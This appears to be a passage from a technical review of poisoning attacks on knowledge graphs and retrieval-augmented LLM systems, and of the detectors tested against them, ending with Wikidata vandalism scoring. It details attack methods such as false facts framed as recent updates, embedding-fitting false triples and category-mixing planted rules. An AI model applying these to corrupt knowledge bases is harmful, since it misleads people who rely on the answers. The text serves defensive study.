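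On Microsoft's software, the graph went from 347 entities and 379 relations to 327 and 390 after the poisoning, so an operator who monitored its size would have noticed little. Yet only 28% of the original relations remained. Some of that turnover may be unrelated to the attack, because a language model can extract different relations from the same text on a second reading. Wen and colleagues don't report how much the graph changes when it is rebuilt from unchanged text. The accuracy results are also imprecise, since each document had only 20 to 30 questions.

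None of the detectors tested was useful. A language model that classified each passage as clean or poisoned caught 12% of the targeted edits and 10% of the universal ones, and most of its alerts were false. A filter for improbable wording caught 6% and 4%, respectively. These detectors examine one passage at a time, but each edited passage reads naturally and the damage is in the connections between passages.

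The remaining detector compared the meaning of each chunk with the original and caught 6% of the universal edits. Hash pinning against the same original would find every edit, but most edits to a Wikipedia page are legitimate.

### A lie presented as an update

Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *KEPo*, returned to planting new text, but made the false claim consistent with the existing graph. The attacker restates the true fact, writes that things have since changed, and presents the false fact as the latest development. Extraction then links the false claim to genuine entities, and the language model may favor it because it appears more recent.

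The table compares this with PoisonedRAG, the older method on which He based the text attack. The figures are average attack success rates over three question sets:

| System | PoisonedRAG | False update |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft GraphRAG, searching summaries | 10.7% | 31.7% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, searching entities | 40.1% | 72.2% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 50.3% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 65.3% |
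| HippoRAG2 | 45.6% | 61.7% |
| Ordinary RAG, no graph | 79.8% | 79.8% |

Building a graph weakened the older attack, but the false update recovered much of the lost success rate. Here a language model counted an attack as successful if the answer supported the attacker's claim, so the rates are not comparable with He's stricter counts. They are still relevant to He's finding that the graph attack was weaker than the text attack, because He deliberately left claims of recency out of the graph attack and used them only in the amendment notices, which the system repeated every time. A graph attack that claimed recency might have succeeded on more than 22 targets.

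Chen and colleagues tested three defences on Microsoft's software: paraphrasing the user's question, telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and scanning that text for suspicious commands. The attack success rate fell from 41.6% to 41.0–41.5% on one question set and from 43.3% to 42.9–43.2% on another. These defences were designed for text that contains hidden commands or depends on the exact wording of a question. A false update needs neither, so their failure was predictable. The team did not test a defence that checks where the text came from.

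The operator of a knowledge base about regulations has to check whether the issuing body published an amendment, because a good forgery can't be told from a genuine amendment by its wording. Both say that an old value was correct and a new one has replaced it. He advises confirming any announced amendment against the official source, and requiring answers to name the document, edition and start date they rely on. LightRAG made mistakes about start dates even without an attacker. When he tested it 18 days before a 2026 amendment took effect, one of its five answers in each of the two collections containing the amendment presented a new rule as already in force.

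## Filtering facts that fit badly in threat and drug graphs

After a pipeline turns a forged amendment into a triple, software can compare the triple with the rest of the graph and flag it if it fits badly. This check doesn't require the source text.

### Measuring the misfit

A common way to measure fit is with an embedding method called TransE, which gives every entity a position and every relation a shift. As Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) explain in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, training adjusts these numbers until the subject's position plus the relation's shift lands close to the object's position. The distance by which a fact misses is its anomaly score:

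anomaly score = ‖subject + relation − object‖

Suppose training on the toy medical graph has given "treats" the shift (3, 1):

| Triple | Subject | Predicted object | Actual object | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| metformin treats type 2 diabetes | (1, 3) | (4, 4) | (4, 4.2) | 0.2 |
| aspirin treats type 2 diabetes | (1, 0) | (4, 1) | (4, 4.2) | 3.2 |

A filter that removes the worst-fitting facts would remove the aspirin triple first. Real embeddings have dozens or hundreds of dimensions, and some methods replace the addition with a small neural network, but the score is still the distance between the predicted and actual positions.

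The example assumes that the false triple had no effect on the positions. But an operator often has to train the embedding on a graph that may already contain poison, and training then moves aspirin so that the false triple fits better. Suppose aspirin has one true fact, that it treats headache, which fits perfectly when aspirin is at (1, 0). The false triple fits perfectly at (1, 3.2). If training averages the two positions and changes nothing else, aspirin ends up at (1, 1.6). Both triples then score 1.6, so the filter can't distinguish them. With nine true facts that all fit perfectly at (1, 0), aspirin moves only to (1, 0.32), where the false triple scores 2.88 and the true ones 0.32. The score therefore works best for entities with many true facts.

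### The ROAR attacks

In *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, Xi, Pang and colleagues (2021) tested such a filter against ROAR, an attack they had designed. Xi and colleagues extended the work in 2023. ROAR targets systems that answer questions by comparing embeddings. For example, a security analyst might enter the affected product and the attack technique, and get back the most likely vulnerability or a fix for it.

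The 2023 threat graph had 996,000 facts about 178,000 entities, taken from public vulnerability reports, a catalogue of attack techniques and a national database of fixes. The medical graph had 5.6 million facts about 85,000 entities, some of them from Hetionet.

In the main form of the attack, the attacker tries to make every question that contains a chosen pattern, such as any question about vulnerabilities in Google Chrome, return a chosen answer without affecting other questions. The attacker could add up to 100 facts, or 0.01% of the threat graph, and knew only part of the graph. The attack raised the share of targeted vulnerability questions with the attacker's answer in the top five from 5% to 55%. For questions about treatments of illnesses with a sore throat, the share rose from 10% to 86%. Accuracy on other questions fell by at most four percentage points.

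In the 2021 experiments, the researchers trained the system on the whole graph, removed the facts with the highest anomaly scores and trained it again. As they raised the share removed from 0% to 10%, the attack became slightly less successful on both the threat graph and a drug-repurposing graph. Ordinary accuracy fell slightly on the threat graph and rose slightly on the drug graph. Xi and colleagues considered the gain in protection marginal.

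In 2023, they removed up to 30%. The table shows how often the right answer to an ordinary question was still in the top five:

| Subject of the questions | Nothing removed | 10% removed | 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 100% | 93% | 72% |
| Diagnoses | 87% | 84% | 67% |
| General facts from Freebase | 70% | 66% | 48% |

Raising the filtered share from 10% to 30% lowered the attack's success on vulnerability questions by 23 percentage points, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary vulnerability questions by 21 points. The loss of accuracy outweighs the protection if most users never ask about Chrome.

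The filter also removes far more legitimate facts than poisoned ones. Ten percent of the threat graph is about 99,600 facts, so even if the filter removed all 100 poisoned facts, its precision would be only 0.1%. Some of the other removed facts would be accidental extraction errors. According to *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025), about 26% of the facts in NELL, an automatically built graph, are wrong. In a graph like that, such errors alone could fill the worst-fitting 10%.

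ROAR also selects false facts in a way that helps them pass the filter. It considers a fact only if the graph already uses that relation between those two categories of entity. It then calculates where the targeted entities would need to move for the attack to succeed, and picks the facts that would fit best there. If training does move the entities to those positions, the false facts fit well. Xi and colleagues use the same formula to rank facts for both the attack and the filter, with the attack taking facts from the top of the ranking and the filter removing facts from the bottom. The filter may still catch some false facts because the attacker has only part of the graph and has to guess the final positions.

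A stronger version of ROAR also planted misleading evidence outside the graph to lead the analyst to ask a slightly different question. The filter had less effect on this version because removing facts from the graph doesn't correct the question.

### Why filtering costs more in sparse graphs

Xi and colleagues attribute the different results on their 2021 graphs to density. Entities in the threat graph had 8.7 links on average, compared with 120.8 in the drug graph.

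Density matters partly because a sparse graph has few spare facts. In the 2023 threat graph, most fixes were linked to exactly one vulnerability, while the average treatment was linked to 16.2 diagnoses. If the filter removes the only link between a vulnerability and its fix, the system has to guess the fix from similar vulnerabilities. A treatment that loses one of 16 links still has 15 to support its position.

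The other reason is that the scores themselves are less reliable, as in the aspirin example with only one true fact. Liu, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Knowledge Graph Error Detection with Contrastive Confidence Adaption*, measured this on Freebase, a collection of general facts, and WordNet, a database of English words. They planted errors amounting to 5% of each graph and used TransE to flag the worst-fitting 5%. When these two shares are equal, precision and recall are the same number, as *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) points out:

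| Planted error | Freebase, 45 links per entity | WordNet, 5 links per entity |
|---|---|---|
| Random entity swapped in | 72.6% | 43.4% |
| Plausible entity swapped in | 30.3% | 36.1% |

Flagging facts at random would have found 5%. Density helped a lot in detecting random errors, but it did not help with plausible ones, such as listing the comedian George Lopez as a disc jockey. An attacker is more likely to use plausible errors.

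Density can't fully explain how much accuracy is lost to filtering, though. In the 2023 experiments, Freebase had about 40 facts per entity and the threat graph fewer than six. Yet with 30% of the facts removed, the Freebase system lost 31% of its original accuracy and the threat-graph system 28%. The comparison is rough because the two systems used different models and answered different kinds of questions.

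Sparse graphs are also easier to poison. Zhang and colleagues chose 100 true facts and tried to make TransE rank them as implausible. On WordNet, deleting one well-chosen fact for each target reduced the share of correct answers in the top ten from 70% to 26%. On Freebase, four deletions per target reduced it only from 49% to 37%. A filter for badly fitting facts can't flag a deletion, because the deleted fact is no longer there to score. Detecting a deletion requires a log or an earlier snapshot of the graph.

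### Changes planted several links away

Suppose an operator wants to protect the answer to whether aspirin treats type 2 diabetes, and checks every fact that mentions either one. Zhang and colleagues designed an indirect attack to get around this kind of check. It changes facts about other entities linked to aspirin or its neighbours, and training passes the effect along those links until aspirin's embedding shifts.

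The operator then has to check a neighbourhood that grows exponentially with distance. If every entity has ten links, there are ten facts about aspirin, about 100 about its neighbours and about 1,000 about the entities one link further out. At the drug graph's density, the figures are about 121, 14,600 and 1.8 million. The real numbers are lower because neighbours share links, but the high density that makes misfit scores more reliable also makes this inspection much harder. Even an operator who found the altered facts might not be able to tell which fact the attacker meant to affect.

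A filter that scores the whole graph can be used without knowing which part was altered, but it catches altered facts only if they are among the worst-fitting in the graph.

The attack is much weaker in practice than this suggests. An entity's position depends on all its facts, so the effect weakens with each step along the chain. The researchers tested changes only one link away from the target, and on WordNet these required 20 added facts per target, compared with six for the direct attack. With TransE, the direct attack lowered the share of correct answers in the top ten from 70% to 53%, and the indirect attack lowered it only to 67%. On Freebase, the indirect attack added 60 facts per target and lowered the share from 49% to 47%. Such small changes could be noise, since deleting random facts about the targets on Freebase raised the share from 49% to 54%. The exponential growth is real,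 but the study did not show that an attack from three or four links away would work.

### A quarter of a million planted falsehoods

A much larger test of these detectors came from research on protecting graphs against theft. *Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes AURA, a system that lets a company mix false triples into its own graph. Every entity and link carries an encrypted tag that records whether it is false. The company's software reads the tags with a secret key and discards the false entries before answering a question, which a thief without the key can't do. In a test with a stolen graph about films, a thief's system using GPT-4o gave wrong answers to 94.7% of the questions it had answered correctly from the clean graph.

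The film graph had 134,741 true triples, and the researchers added 252,145 false ones. They then tried to find them without the key:

| Detector | What it examines | False triples caught |
|---|---|---|
| OddBall | Statistics such as an entity's number of links | 10,352 (4.1%) |
| Node2Vec check | Whether a triple is consistent in meaning | 8,321 (3.3%) |
| Either of the above | | 13,924 (5.5%) |
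| SEKA | Structure and meaning together | 5.5% |
| TransE, trained on the clean graph | Misfit score | 19.8% |

These figures measure recall even though the graph's owner planted the false triples. A thief cleaning a stolen graph has the same task as an operator looking for poison, and the detectors receive no information about who added a triple or why. The owner also has a complete list of the false triples and can easily count how many each detector caught.

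The false-positive rate is missing. Unless OddBall flagged a much smaller share of the true triples, its result is no better than chance. The 19.8% for TransE also depends on a cut-off, and a stricter one would have removed more of both the true and the poisoned triples.

The TransE result is still the most relevant to a curated knowledge base. Wang and colleagues call this test impossible in practice because a thief has no clean copy to train on, but an operator who kept a trusted snapshot would have one. Training on that snapshot would keep poison from shifting the embedding, but even with clean training data, the filter missed four out of five false triples.

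The way AURA makes its false triples explains much of this. Some contain wrong objects that a link-prediction model ranked as most likely, such as Martin Scorsese as the director of *Titanic*. A misfit score is bound to have trouble with these, because a similar score selected them for their good fit. Others involve an invented entity that copies all the links of a real one, so its number of links looks normal.

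AURA differs from a small targeted attack in ways that could make its false triples either easier or harder to detect. False triples made up 65% of the graph, so a detector trained on it would have learned what a normal triple looks like mostly from false data. An attacker who adds 100 facts to a million can't distort the statistics that much, which should make each false fact easier to recognise, but those 100 facts would also be much harder to find among the false alarms. AURA spreads its triples across the whole graph, while ROAR concentrates its facts around a few entities, where an unusual number of new links might stand out. The owner using AURA also knows the entire graph, which an outside attacker usually doesn't. The 4.1% result therefore shows that well-made false triples can pass a degree-based detector in bulk, but it is not an estimate of how many of ROAR's facts the same detector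 would miss.

### Careless, bulk and type-violating insertions

The detectors did better against cruder versions of AURA. When all the false triples came from a language model, the structural detector caught 20.7% of them, up from 4.1%. When they all came from link prediction, the semantic detector caught 28.7%, up from 3.3%. Nearly three-quarters of random swaps in Freebase were caught. An attacker who inserts names without checking whether they fit therefore runs a real risk of being detected.

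The most obvious errors that filtering catches are triples that join the wrong types of thing. In *Guiding Graph Embeddings using Path-Ranking Methods for Error Detection in noisy Knowledge Graphs* (2020), human annotators judged more than 85% of the lowest-scoring triples in a graph extracted from text to be wrong and only about 8% to be correct. One of these triples stated that Denmark is part of neurons. A simple rule about which categories a relation may join would also catch that error, but it would miss ROAR's facts, which all obey such a rule.

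Alerts are more reliable when the graph contains more false facts, provided that those facts fit badly. In tests on part of NELL, *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* reports that, of the 5% of triples that fit worst under TransE, 38.3% were errors when 5% of the graph was wrong and 70.2% were errors when 15% was wrong. A degree-based detector might also flag an obscure entity that suddenly gained dozens of links. ROAR's 100 facts could stand out this way in a graph where the average entity has nine links, but Xi and colleagues did not test such a detector.

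Adding text to the misfit score has not solved the problem. *SERAG* (Moncla, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) combines a TransE-style score with one based on the wording of the subject, relation and object. The test used a graph of political events in which one triple in ten was false. GPT-4.1 had written the false events, which were meant to be implausible but used only names and relations already in the data. The detector caught 45.1% of them with a precision of 30.8%, which implies that it also flagged about 11% of the genuine events. On events later than those it had trained on, recall fell to 38.9% and precision to 26.2%. These conditions favoured the detector, because it had learned from labelled examples by the same generator.

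Much of the damage in the ROAR experiments came from deleting facts automatically. A curator could instead score only new facts against a trusted snapshot and read the worst-fitting ones before accepting them. If 1,000 facts arrive in a week, the worst 5% is 50 facts, which one person can check against their sources. This would keep out a claim that Denmark is part of neurons without removing any true facts from the graph. However, a false treatment for diabetes that was chosen to fit well could still be among the 950 facts that nobody reads.

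## Outlier detectors on a base of sixty policy rules

The misfit scores in the threat and drug graphs depend on links between entities. A base of written rules has no links, so a detector has to compare the wording of the rules instead. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues tested six detectors on a small base of such rules in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026). They used the same 24 false rules for all six, so the results are directly comparable.

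The base holds 60 rules for simulated drones, ground vehicles and a robot guarding the gates of a military checkpoint. Twenty are workflow rules, 20 are rules of engagement and 20 describe what each machine can do. When an operator gives an order, software retrieves the three rules whose embeddings are most similar to the order's and passes them to a language model, which assigns the machines.

The simulated attacker could add rules but not change existing ones. Each false rule sent every machine to one gate, which would leave the others unguarded. Its wording mixed terms from all three categories, so it resembled almost any order. With one false rule in the base, the software retrieved it for 17 of 20 test orders. With five, false rules made up an average of 2.65 of the three rules retrieved.

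### How five standard detectors work

Each rule's embedding has 768 numbers, which the detectors treat as the position of a point. They use these positions in different ways:

- DBSCAN looks for crowds. A point with enough neighbours within a set distance starts a group, and the group grows outwards for as long as it keeps reaching crowded points. DBSCAN flags any point that no group reaches.
- Local outlier factor compares the density around a point with the density around its nearest neighbours. It flags a point whose surroundings are much emptier than theirs.
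- K-Means divides the points into a chosen number of groups, each with a centre, so that every point belongs to the nearest centre. It needs an extra rule to flag anything, such as picking out the points furthest from their centre.
- Isolation forest chooses one of the 768 numbers at random, splits the points at a random value, and repeats this until each point is alone. After many rounds, it flags the points that took the fewest splits to isolate.
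- A one-class SVM (support vector machine) learns a boundary around examples that the operator knows to be good, and flags anything outside it.

### Thirteen out of twenty-four

The sixth detector in the table, CLD-KB, is the team's own:

| Detector | False rules caught (of 24) | Genuine rules flagged (of 60) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN | 0 | not reported | 0 |
| Local outlier factor | 0 | not reported | 0 |
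| K-Means | 13 | 1 | 0.684 |
| Isolation forest | 13 | 0 | 0.703 |
| One-class SVM | 24 | 1 | 0.980 |
| CLD-KB | 24 | 0 | 1.000 |

K-Means and isolation forest both had a recall of 13/24, or 0.54. If every alert is correct, precision is 1, and

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.5417 / (1 + 0.5417) = 0.703

That matches the score for isolation forest. K-Means' slightly lower score implies one false alarm, since 13 correct alerts out of 14 give a precision of 0.93 and an F1 of 0.684.

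Catching half of the false rules gave little protection, because one missed rule is enough to corrupt a decision. With either detector running, the language model received no false rules for about 45% of orders when the base contained few of them, and for 10% to 20% of orders when it contained more. If a detector has a 54% chance of catching each false rule independently, it catches five out of five about 5% of the time.

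The one-class SVM reached 96% precision, with one false alarm, in a test where 29% of the rules were false. If only one rule had been false, the same false alarm would have reduced precision to 50%.

### Why the false rules did not look isolated

Solanki and colleagues say DBSCAN and local outlier factor scored zero because the false rules were close to typical orders. This put the rules in a dense region, and these two detectors flag points in sparse ones.

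The one-class SVM's result complicates this explanation. The boundary it drew around the genuine rules enclosed none of the false ones, though it should have enclosed at least some if the false rules had been scattered among the genuine ones.

The false rules may also have hidden one another by forming a cluster of similar anomalies, an effect that *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* (2023) calls masking. All 24 followed one pattern, so each had 23 others close to it. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, a guide from the software library scikit-learn, suggests comparing each point with about 20 neighbours under local outlier factor, or 35 when outliers exceed 10% of the data. With 20, every neighbour of a false rule could be another false rule, and its surroundings would look normal. The team does not report how many neighbours it used.

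Masking would also fit isolation forest's better result. In simulations, *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection* (2019) found that local outlier factor classed some members of a separate cluster of anomalies as normal, while isolation forest did not. But according to *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (2025), isolation forest catches every member only if the gap between the cluster and the normal points is large enough, and the required gap grows with the square of the number of normal points.

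A one-class SVM trained only on genuine rules avoids masking, because the false rules have no influence on the boundary.

Scoring each false rule alone against the 60 genuine ones would show whether masking or the false rules' position caused the misses. Local outlier factor should begin to catch them if the cause was masking, but should still fail if it was position. The team reports no such test, although a lone false rule is the realistic case, since one was enough to affect most orders.

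Some newer detectors treat clustering as a warning sign, because poisoned documents are often similar to one another. *GuardRAG* (2026) found that in 896 of 900 cases, the poisoned documents retrieved for a question were closer to one another than to the genuine documents. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links unusually similar documents and flags any group of at least three in which every document is linked to every other. Across nine attacks and six document collections, the average share of poisoned documents it missed ranged from 0% to 34%, depending on the attack.

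The average false-positive rate was below 2%. On 2.68 million passages, the rate of 1.8% means the detector flagged about 48,000 genuine passages while searching for 500 planted ones. Jin and colleagues found that removing these genuine passages did little harm, because other passages repeated the same facts. In a base of 60 rules, however, a removed rule may have no substitute. A lone false rule would also escape this detector, because it would not be part of a group.

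### Distance from three categories

CLD-KB combines a one-class SVM with a check based on the base's own categories. This check finds the most similar workflow rule, the most similar rule of engagement and the most similar capability rule, and measures the distance to each. It then subtracts the smallest distance from the largest:

spread = largest distance − smallest distance

Suppose a rule is at distances of 0.05, 0.28 and 0.30 from its nearest neighbours in the three categories. Its spread is 0.25, so it clearly resembles one category more than another. A false rule that mixes all three vocabularies might have distances of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.22, for a spread of only 0.07.

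In the experiment, every genuine rule had a spread above 0.20 and every false one a spread below 0.15. The team set the threshold at 0.17. CLD-KB flags a rule if its spread is below the threshold or the SVM classifies it as suspicious, then moves down the list of retrieved rules until it has three that pass. It kept every false rule from reaching the language model at all the poisoning levels tested, and added about 7 milliseconds per order.

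### What the perfect score rests on

The team wrote false rules that mixed the three categories, then built a feature that measures mixing. It also chose the threshold from the gap it observed in the same 84 rules. The perfect score therefore applies only to these rules and is not an independent estimate of how well the feature would separate others.

The samples are also small. Catching all 24 false rules is compatible with a true recall as low as 86%, and raising no false alarms on 60 rules is compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as 6%. Even those limits assume that the false rules are a random sample of possible attacks, but they all came from one recipe.

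The test also included no new genuine rules, which both of CLD-KB's checks might reject. Under the team's definition of spread, an existing rule's nearest neighbour is itself, at a distance of zero, an advantage that a new rule lacks. Suppose an existing capability rule is 0.25 from its furthest category. Its spread is 0.25, and it passes. If the operator had added the same rule later, and the closest existing rule was 0.12 away, its spread would be 0.13, and CLD-KB would flag it. Leaving each rule out of the base while scoring it would show how much of the gap comes from this effect.

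The SVM's settings raise the same doubt. It calculates the similarity between two rules as exp(−0.1*d*²), where *d* is the distance between their embeddings after rescaling. Each of the 768 rescaled numbers adds about 2 to *d*² on average, so for a typical pair *d*² is about 1,500 and the similarity is practically zero. The SVM would therefore reject almost any new rule, true or false, unless it was a near-copy of an existing one.

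The evaluation already uses a verified copy of the base to decide whether a rule is false. Comparing the live base with that copy would catch all 24 additions with no false alarms, so a detector that rejects every new rule does not need statistics. Statistical checks are useful for deciding whether to accept a new rule, but the experiment did not test that case.

The category check also does not explain why CLD-KB beat the standalone one-class SVM. CLD-KB flags a rule when either check does, so adding the category check to the SVM can only add alerts. The standalone SVM raised one false alarm and CLD-KB raised none, so the SVM inside CLD-KB must have had different settings that removed the false alarm.

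The results may also depend on the embedding model, and the team used only one. In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) tested ten detectors on finding spam among text messages. The detectors' average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.91 depending on how the embeddings were produced. More elaborate detectors were no better than simple ones such as a one-class SVM, so changing the embedding might help more than changing the detector.

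The attacker in the study knew the embedding model and the three categories but did not know about CLD-KB, and did not try to avoid the detector. Solanki and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work, along with paraphrased rules and false rules written in the style of a single category. They expect the SVM to catch the single-category rules but did not test this.

The document filter that Mohanty and colleagues defeated shows how much this omission can matter. It blocked poison on 99 of 100 questions until they reformatted the planted documents. Every planted document had scored exactly 0.500, the minimum for blocking, because of a single feature that the reformatting removed. CLD-KB's category check also depends on one feature.

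An attacker able to edit existing rules could also reverse a rule's meaning by changing one word. That change may barely move the rule's embedding, as with the altered digits in Patil's tax documents, so the edited rule would probably pass the category check.

### What the categories can and cannot catch

The categories still provide a useful signal. They are a simple schema, a set of types that every entry must fit, and the false rules stood out because they fitted no type. DBSCAN and local outlier factor, which did not use the categories, caught nothing.

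Genuine rules do not always fit one category, however. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026), by the same team, lists an earlier version of the base with 30 rules. One workflow rule requires at least one machine at each gate, and one capability rule warns against movements that leave gates uncovered. The spread allows for overlap between two categories as long as the third is far away. But a sensible new rule, such as keeping a drone at every gate while the robot warns an unidentified driver, involves all three and could raise a false alarm.

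CLD-KB permanently deletes, without human review, any rule it flags. In a base this small, a curator could review each flagged rule instead. Authors could also state the category of every new rule, so that software can check whether the rule's closest neighbours belong to the same category. A mismatch would be a reason to ask the author for a source, or to split the rule in two.

This would not stop a false rule that fits its category. Suppose an attacker adds a rule that drones with low batteries may stay at their gates. It reads like an ordinary capability rule, but it contradicts one in the earlier list, which requires those drones to return to base or be replaced. To catch the contradiction, a person or program would have to compare what the two rules require.

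A knowledge graph's schema has the same limit: "aspirin treats type 2 diabetes" joins a drug to a disease, just as "treats" requires.

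## Scoring edits to Wikidata

The outlier detectors for drug graphs and policy rules don't use information about who added a fact. Wikidata, a public knowledge graph that anyone can edit, records who made each change. Volunteers called patrollers review edits after they go live, and software scores the edits to help patrollers choose which to read. In *WiDiff*, Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues (2026) processed the graph's whole history up to June 2025, a total of 120.8 million entities and 2.31 billion revisions.

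False entries can reach people who have never heard of Wikidata. In 2017, somebody vandalised the entry for Bulgaria, and iPhone users who asked for the national anthem were told it was the pop song "Despacito". Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025) recount the case in *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*.

### What the history and the references prove

Whenever someone saves an edit, Wikidata stores the time, the account, a comment and a full copy of the entry. Anyone can therefore see what changed and which account changed it, but not who was using the account or whether the change was right.

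Editors don't sign individual facts, so readers have to trust that Wikimedia's servers kept the log correctly. A proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator, the project's public task tracker, would have let editors sign statements. One commenter there favoured signing references instead, to certify that somebody had opened the source and confirmed that it matched the data.

A reference shows only where an editor claims to have found a fact. In a discussion published by The Signpost (2015), Wikipedia's community newspaper, Daniel Kinzler of Wikimedia Deutschland wrote that Wikidata "just tries to represent other people's statements about the world". Another participant pointed out that the statement naming Jerusalem as Israel's capital cited Wikidata's own entry for Israel.

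Editors can also mark a statement as preferred or deprecated without changing its text. Deprecating a true statement could hide it from software that skips deprecated statements. Cortés and colleagues found that 35% of deprecations came with a reason. Editors reversed just 0.14% of deprecations within four weeks. The team takes this as a hint that these changes are reliable, but it could equally mean that hardly anyone checks them.

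### Content, editor and context

In *Vandalism Detection in Wikidata*, Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues (2016) built an early detector called WDVD. They collected 24 million edits by people and counted as vandalism the 103,000 (0.4%) that trusted editors had reversed with a tool meant for undoing vandalism. Vandalism made up 1.3% of edits to names and descriptions, but only 0.2% of edits to the facts in an entry.

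WDVD computes 47 features of each edit. Twenty-seven describe the content, such as the share of capital letters or swear words, and only three of those concern the fact itself. Ten describe the editor, including their country and how much they have edited before. The other ten describe the context, such as how often people edit the entry and whether Wikidata's abuse filter, a set of hand-written rules, has tagged the edit. About 40% of the edits the filter tagged were vandalism, compared with 0.03% of those made with semi-automatic tools.

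The detector also considers consecutive edits by one person to one entry together, because vandalism seldom consists of a single edit. In one example, an unregistered user renamed Barack Obama "Barack Obama Aloha" and added a nonsense alias within the same minute.

Each edit gets a score, and the operator can set two thresholds. Software reverts edits above the higher one, and patrollers review the remaining edits above the lower one. The team concluded that WDVD could revert 30% of vandalism automatically, and that patrollers could find 98.8% of it by reviewing a tenth of all edits. Precision at that lower threshold is 2%, so patrollers would read 49 harmless edits for every case of vandalism. Wikidata received over two million manual edits a month at the time, so they would have had more than 200,000 to review.

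A year later, five teams tried to improve on this in a contest, the WSDM Cup. Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues (2017), in *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017*, describe a corpus of 82 million edits, of which about 198,000 counted as vandalism. The detectors had to score the last two months as a stream, with almost no view of later edits. That test set held 10.4 million edits, and about one in a thousand was vandalism. With the threshold at 0.5, three of the detectors scored as follows:

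| Detector | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffaloberry, the winner | 68.2% | 26.4% | 0.947 |
| WDVD | 77.9% | 14.7% | 0.932 |
| Honeyberry, with a bug fixed | 0.4% | 85.4% | 0.928 |

The three AUROCs are nearly the same, but at this threshold Honeyberry flagged more than a fifth of all edits and Buffaloberry flagged about one in 2,400. The contest ranked entries by AUROC alone, so the teams had little reason to tune the threshold. An operator could not tell from the last column alone how many alerts to expect.

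All the detectors did better on names and descriptions than on facts. The organisers explain that vandals usually damage text in obvious ways, with swear words or odd capitals, whereas a false fact is wrong only in its meaning.

### Turning a changed fact into a sentence

The newer system that Trokhymovych and colleagues call Graph2Text tries to read that meaning. It works in three steps:

1. Software lists every change in an edit and writes each one as text, with a prefix for an insertion, a removal or a replacement. It replaces Wikidata's numeric identifiers with English names, so the model receives words such as "Bulgaria", "anthem" and "Despacito".
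2. A multilingual language model with about 178 million parameters scores each change, and the software averages the scores over the edit. One false change among many harmless ones may therefore get a low average.
3. A second classifier combines the average with facts about the edit and the editor, such as the age of the account, and estimates the probability that somebody will revert the edit.

The model is small because Wikidata receives about ten edits a second and Wikimedia's servers had no graphics processors for this work. It doesn't yet process changes to ranks, so it wouldn't detect a wrongly deprecated fact from the edit's content.

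The Graph2Text dataset contains 4.84 million edits, selected from two years of edits made through Wikidata's web interface. The last three months, 645,264 edits, served as the test set. To catch 99% of the reverted edits, patrollers would have to review 29% of the test set with Graph2Text, compared with 55% with ORES, the scoring service that Wikimedia was using. With Graph2Text, they could catch 90% by reviewing 9% of the edits, and 70% by reviewing 4%.

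ORES had looked far better in its own evaluation. Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli reported in *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata* (2017) that patrollers could catch 89% of vandalism by reviewing 1.8% of human edits, or roughly 1,400 a day. The two tests differ too much to compare directly. The 2025 test left out edits made with other tools, which are nearly always harmless and easy to score. It also counted reverted edits by trusted users, which the ORES test had labelled legitimate.

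The 2025 test set contained a much higher share of bad edits than patrollers normally see, because the team kept all the reverted edits and only a sample of the others. Reverted edits made up 6.2% of the set, which implies a precision of about 62% at 90% recall. If the share were 0.2%, as in the 2016 test, the same threshold would flag about 4% of edits, and only about one in 20 of those would be bad.

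Wikimedia has since added revert-risk scores to Wikidata entries in a data feed for customers, through a task completed in 2026 (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Integrate revertrisk to wikidata*). If the scoring service fails to respond, the entry is sent without a score, so a missing score doesn't indicate low risk.

### When nobody reverts the false edit

All these systems learn from reverts, but a revert is a poor indicator of vandalism. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) gives the example of a newcomer who breaks an article's formatting, notices and undoes the edit a minute later. Wikipedia tags the edit as reverted although nobody else rejected it. Trokhymovych and colleagues removed such self-reverts and edit wars, in which people repeatedly undo each other's changes. The two groups together made up 57.7% of the edits first labelled as reverted.

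The opposite error, counting a false edit as legitimate because nobody noticed it, matters more for poisoning. Missing such an edit doesn't lower a detector's measured recall, and flagging it is scored as a false positive.

Heindorf, Scholten and colleagues (2019), in *Debiasing Vandalism Detection Models at Wikidata*, provide the data to estimate how common this is. They took the contest's test period, kept only edits to links between entities, and had a reviewer judge 250 edits from each of four groups without knowing which group an edit came from. The last column below scales those results up to the full group:

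| Group | Edits | Vandalism among the 250 | Implied vandalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered, reverted | 2,061 | 231 | 1,900 |
| Unregistered, not reverted | 10,270 | 61 | 2,500 |
| Registered, reverted | 368 | 221 | 330 |
| Registered, not reverted | 547,825 | 11 | 24,100 |

On these figures, patrollers had reverted only about 8% of the vandalism. The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the 11 edits in the last row, but even allowing for chance in that row, the share is only about 5% to 13%. A detector with 90% recall on the reverted edits would have a true recall of about 7% if it missed all the unreverted vandalism. It would probably catch some of it, but the usual test can't show how much.

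Unregistered users made 85% of the edits labeled as vandalism, but registered users made most of the vandalism that patrollers missed. This review may also have missed false facts that were plausible enough to fool the reviewers.

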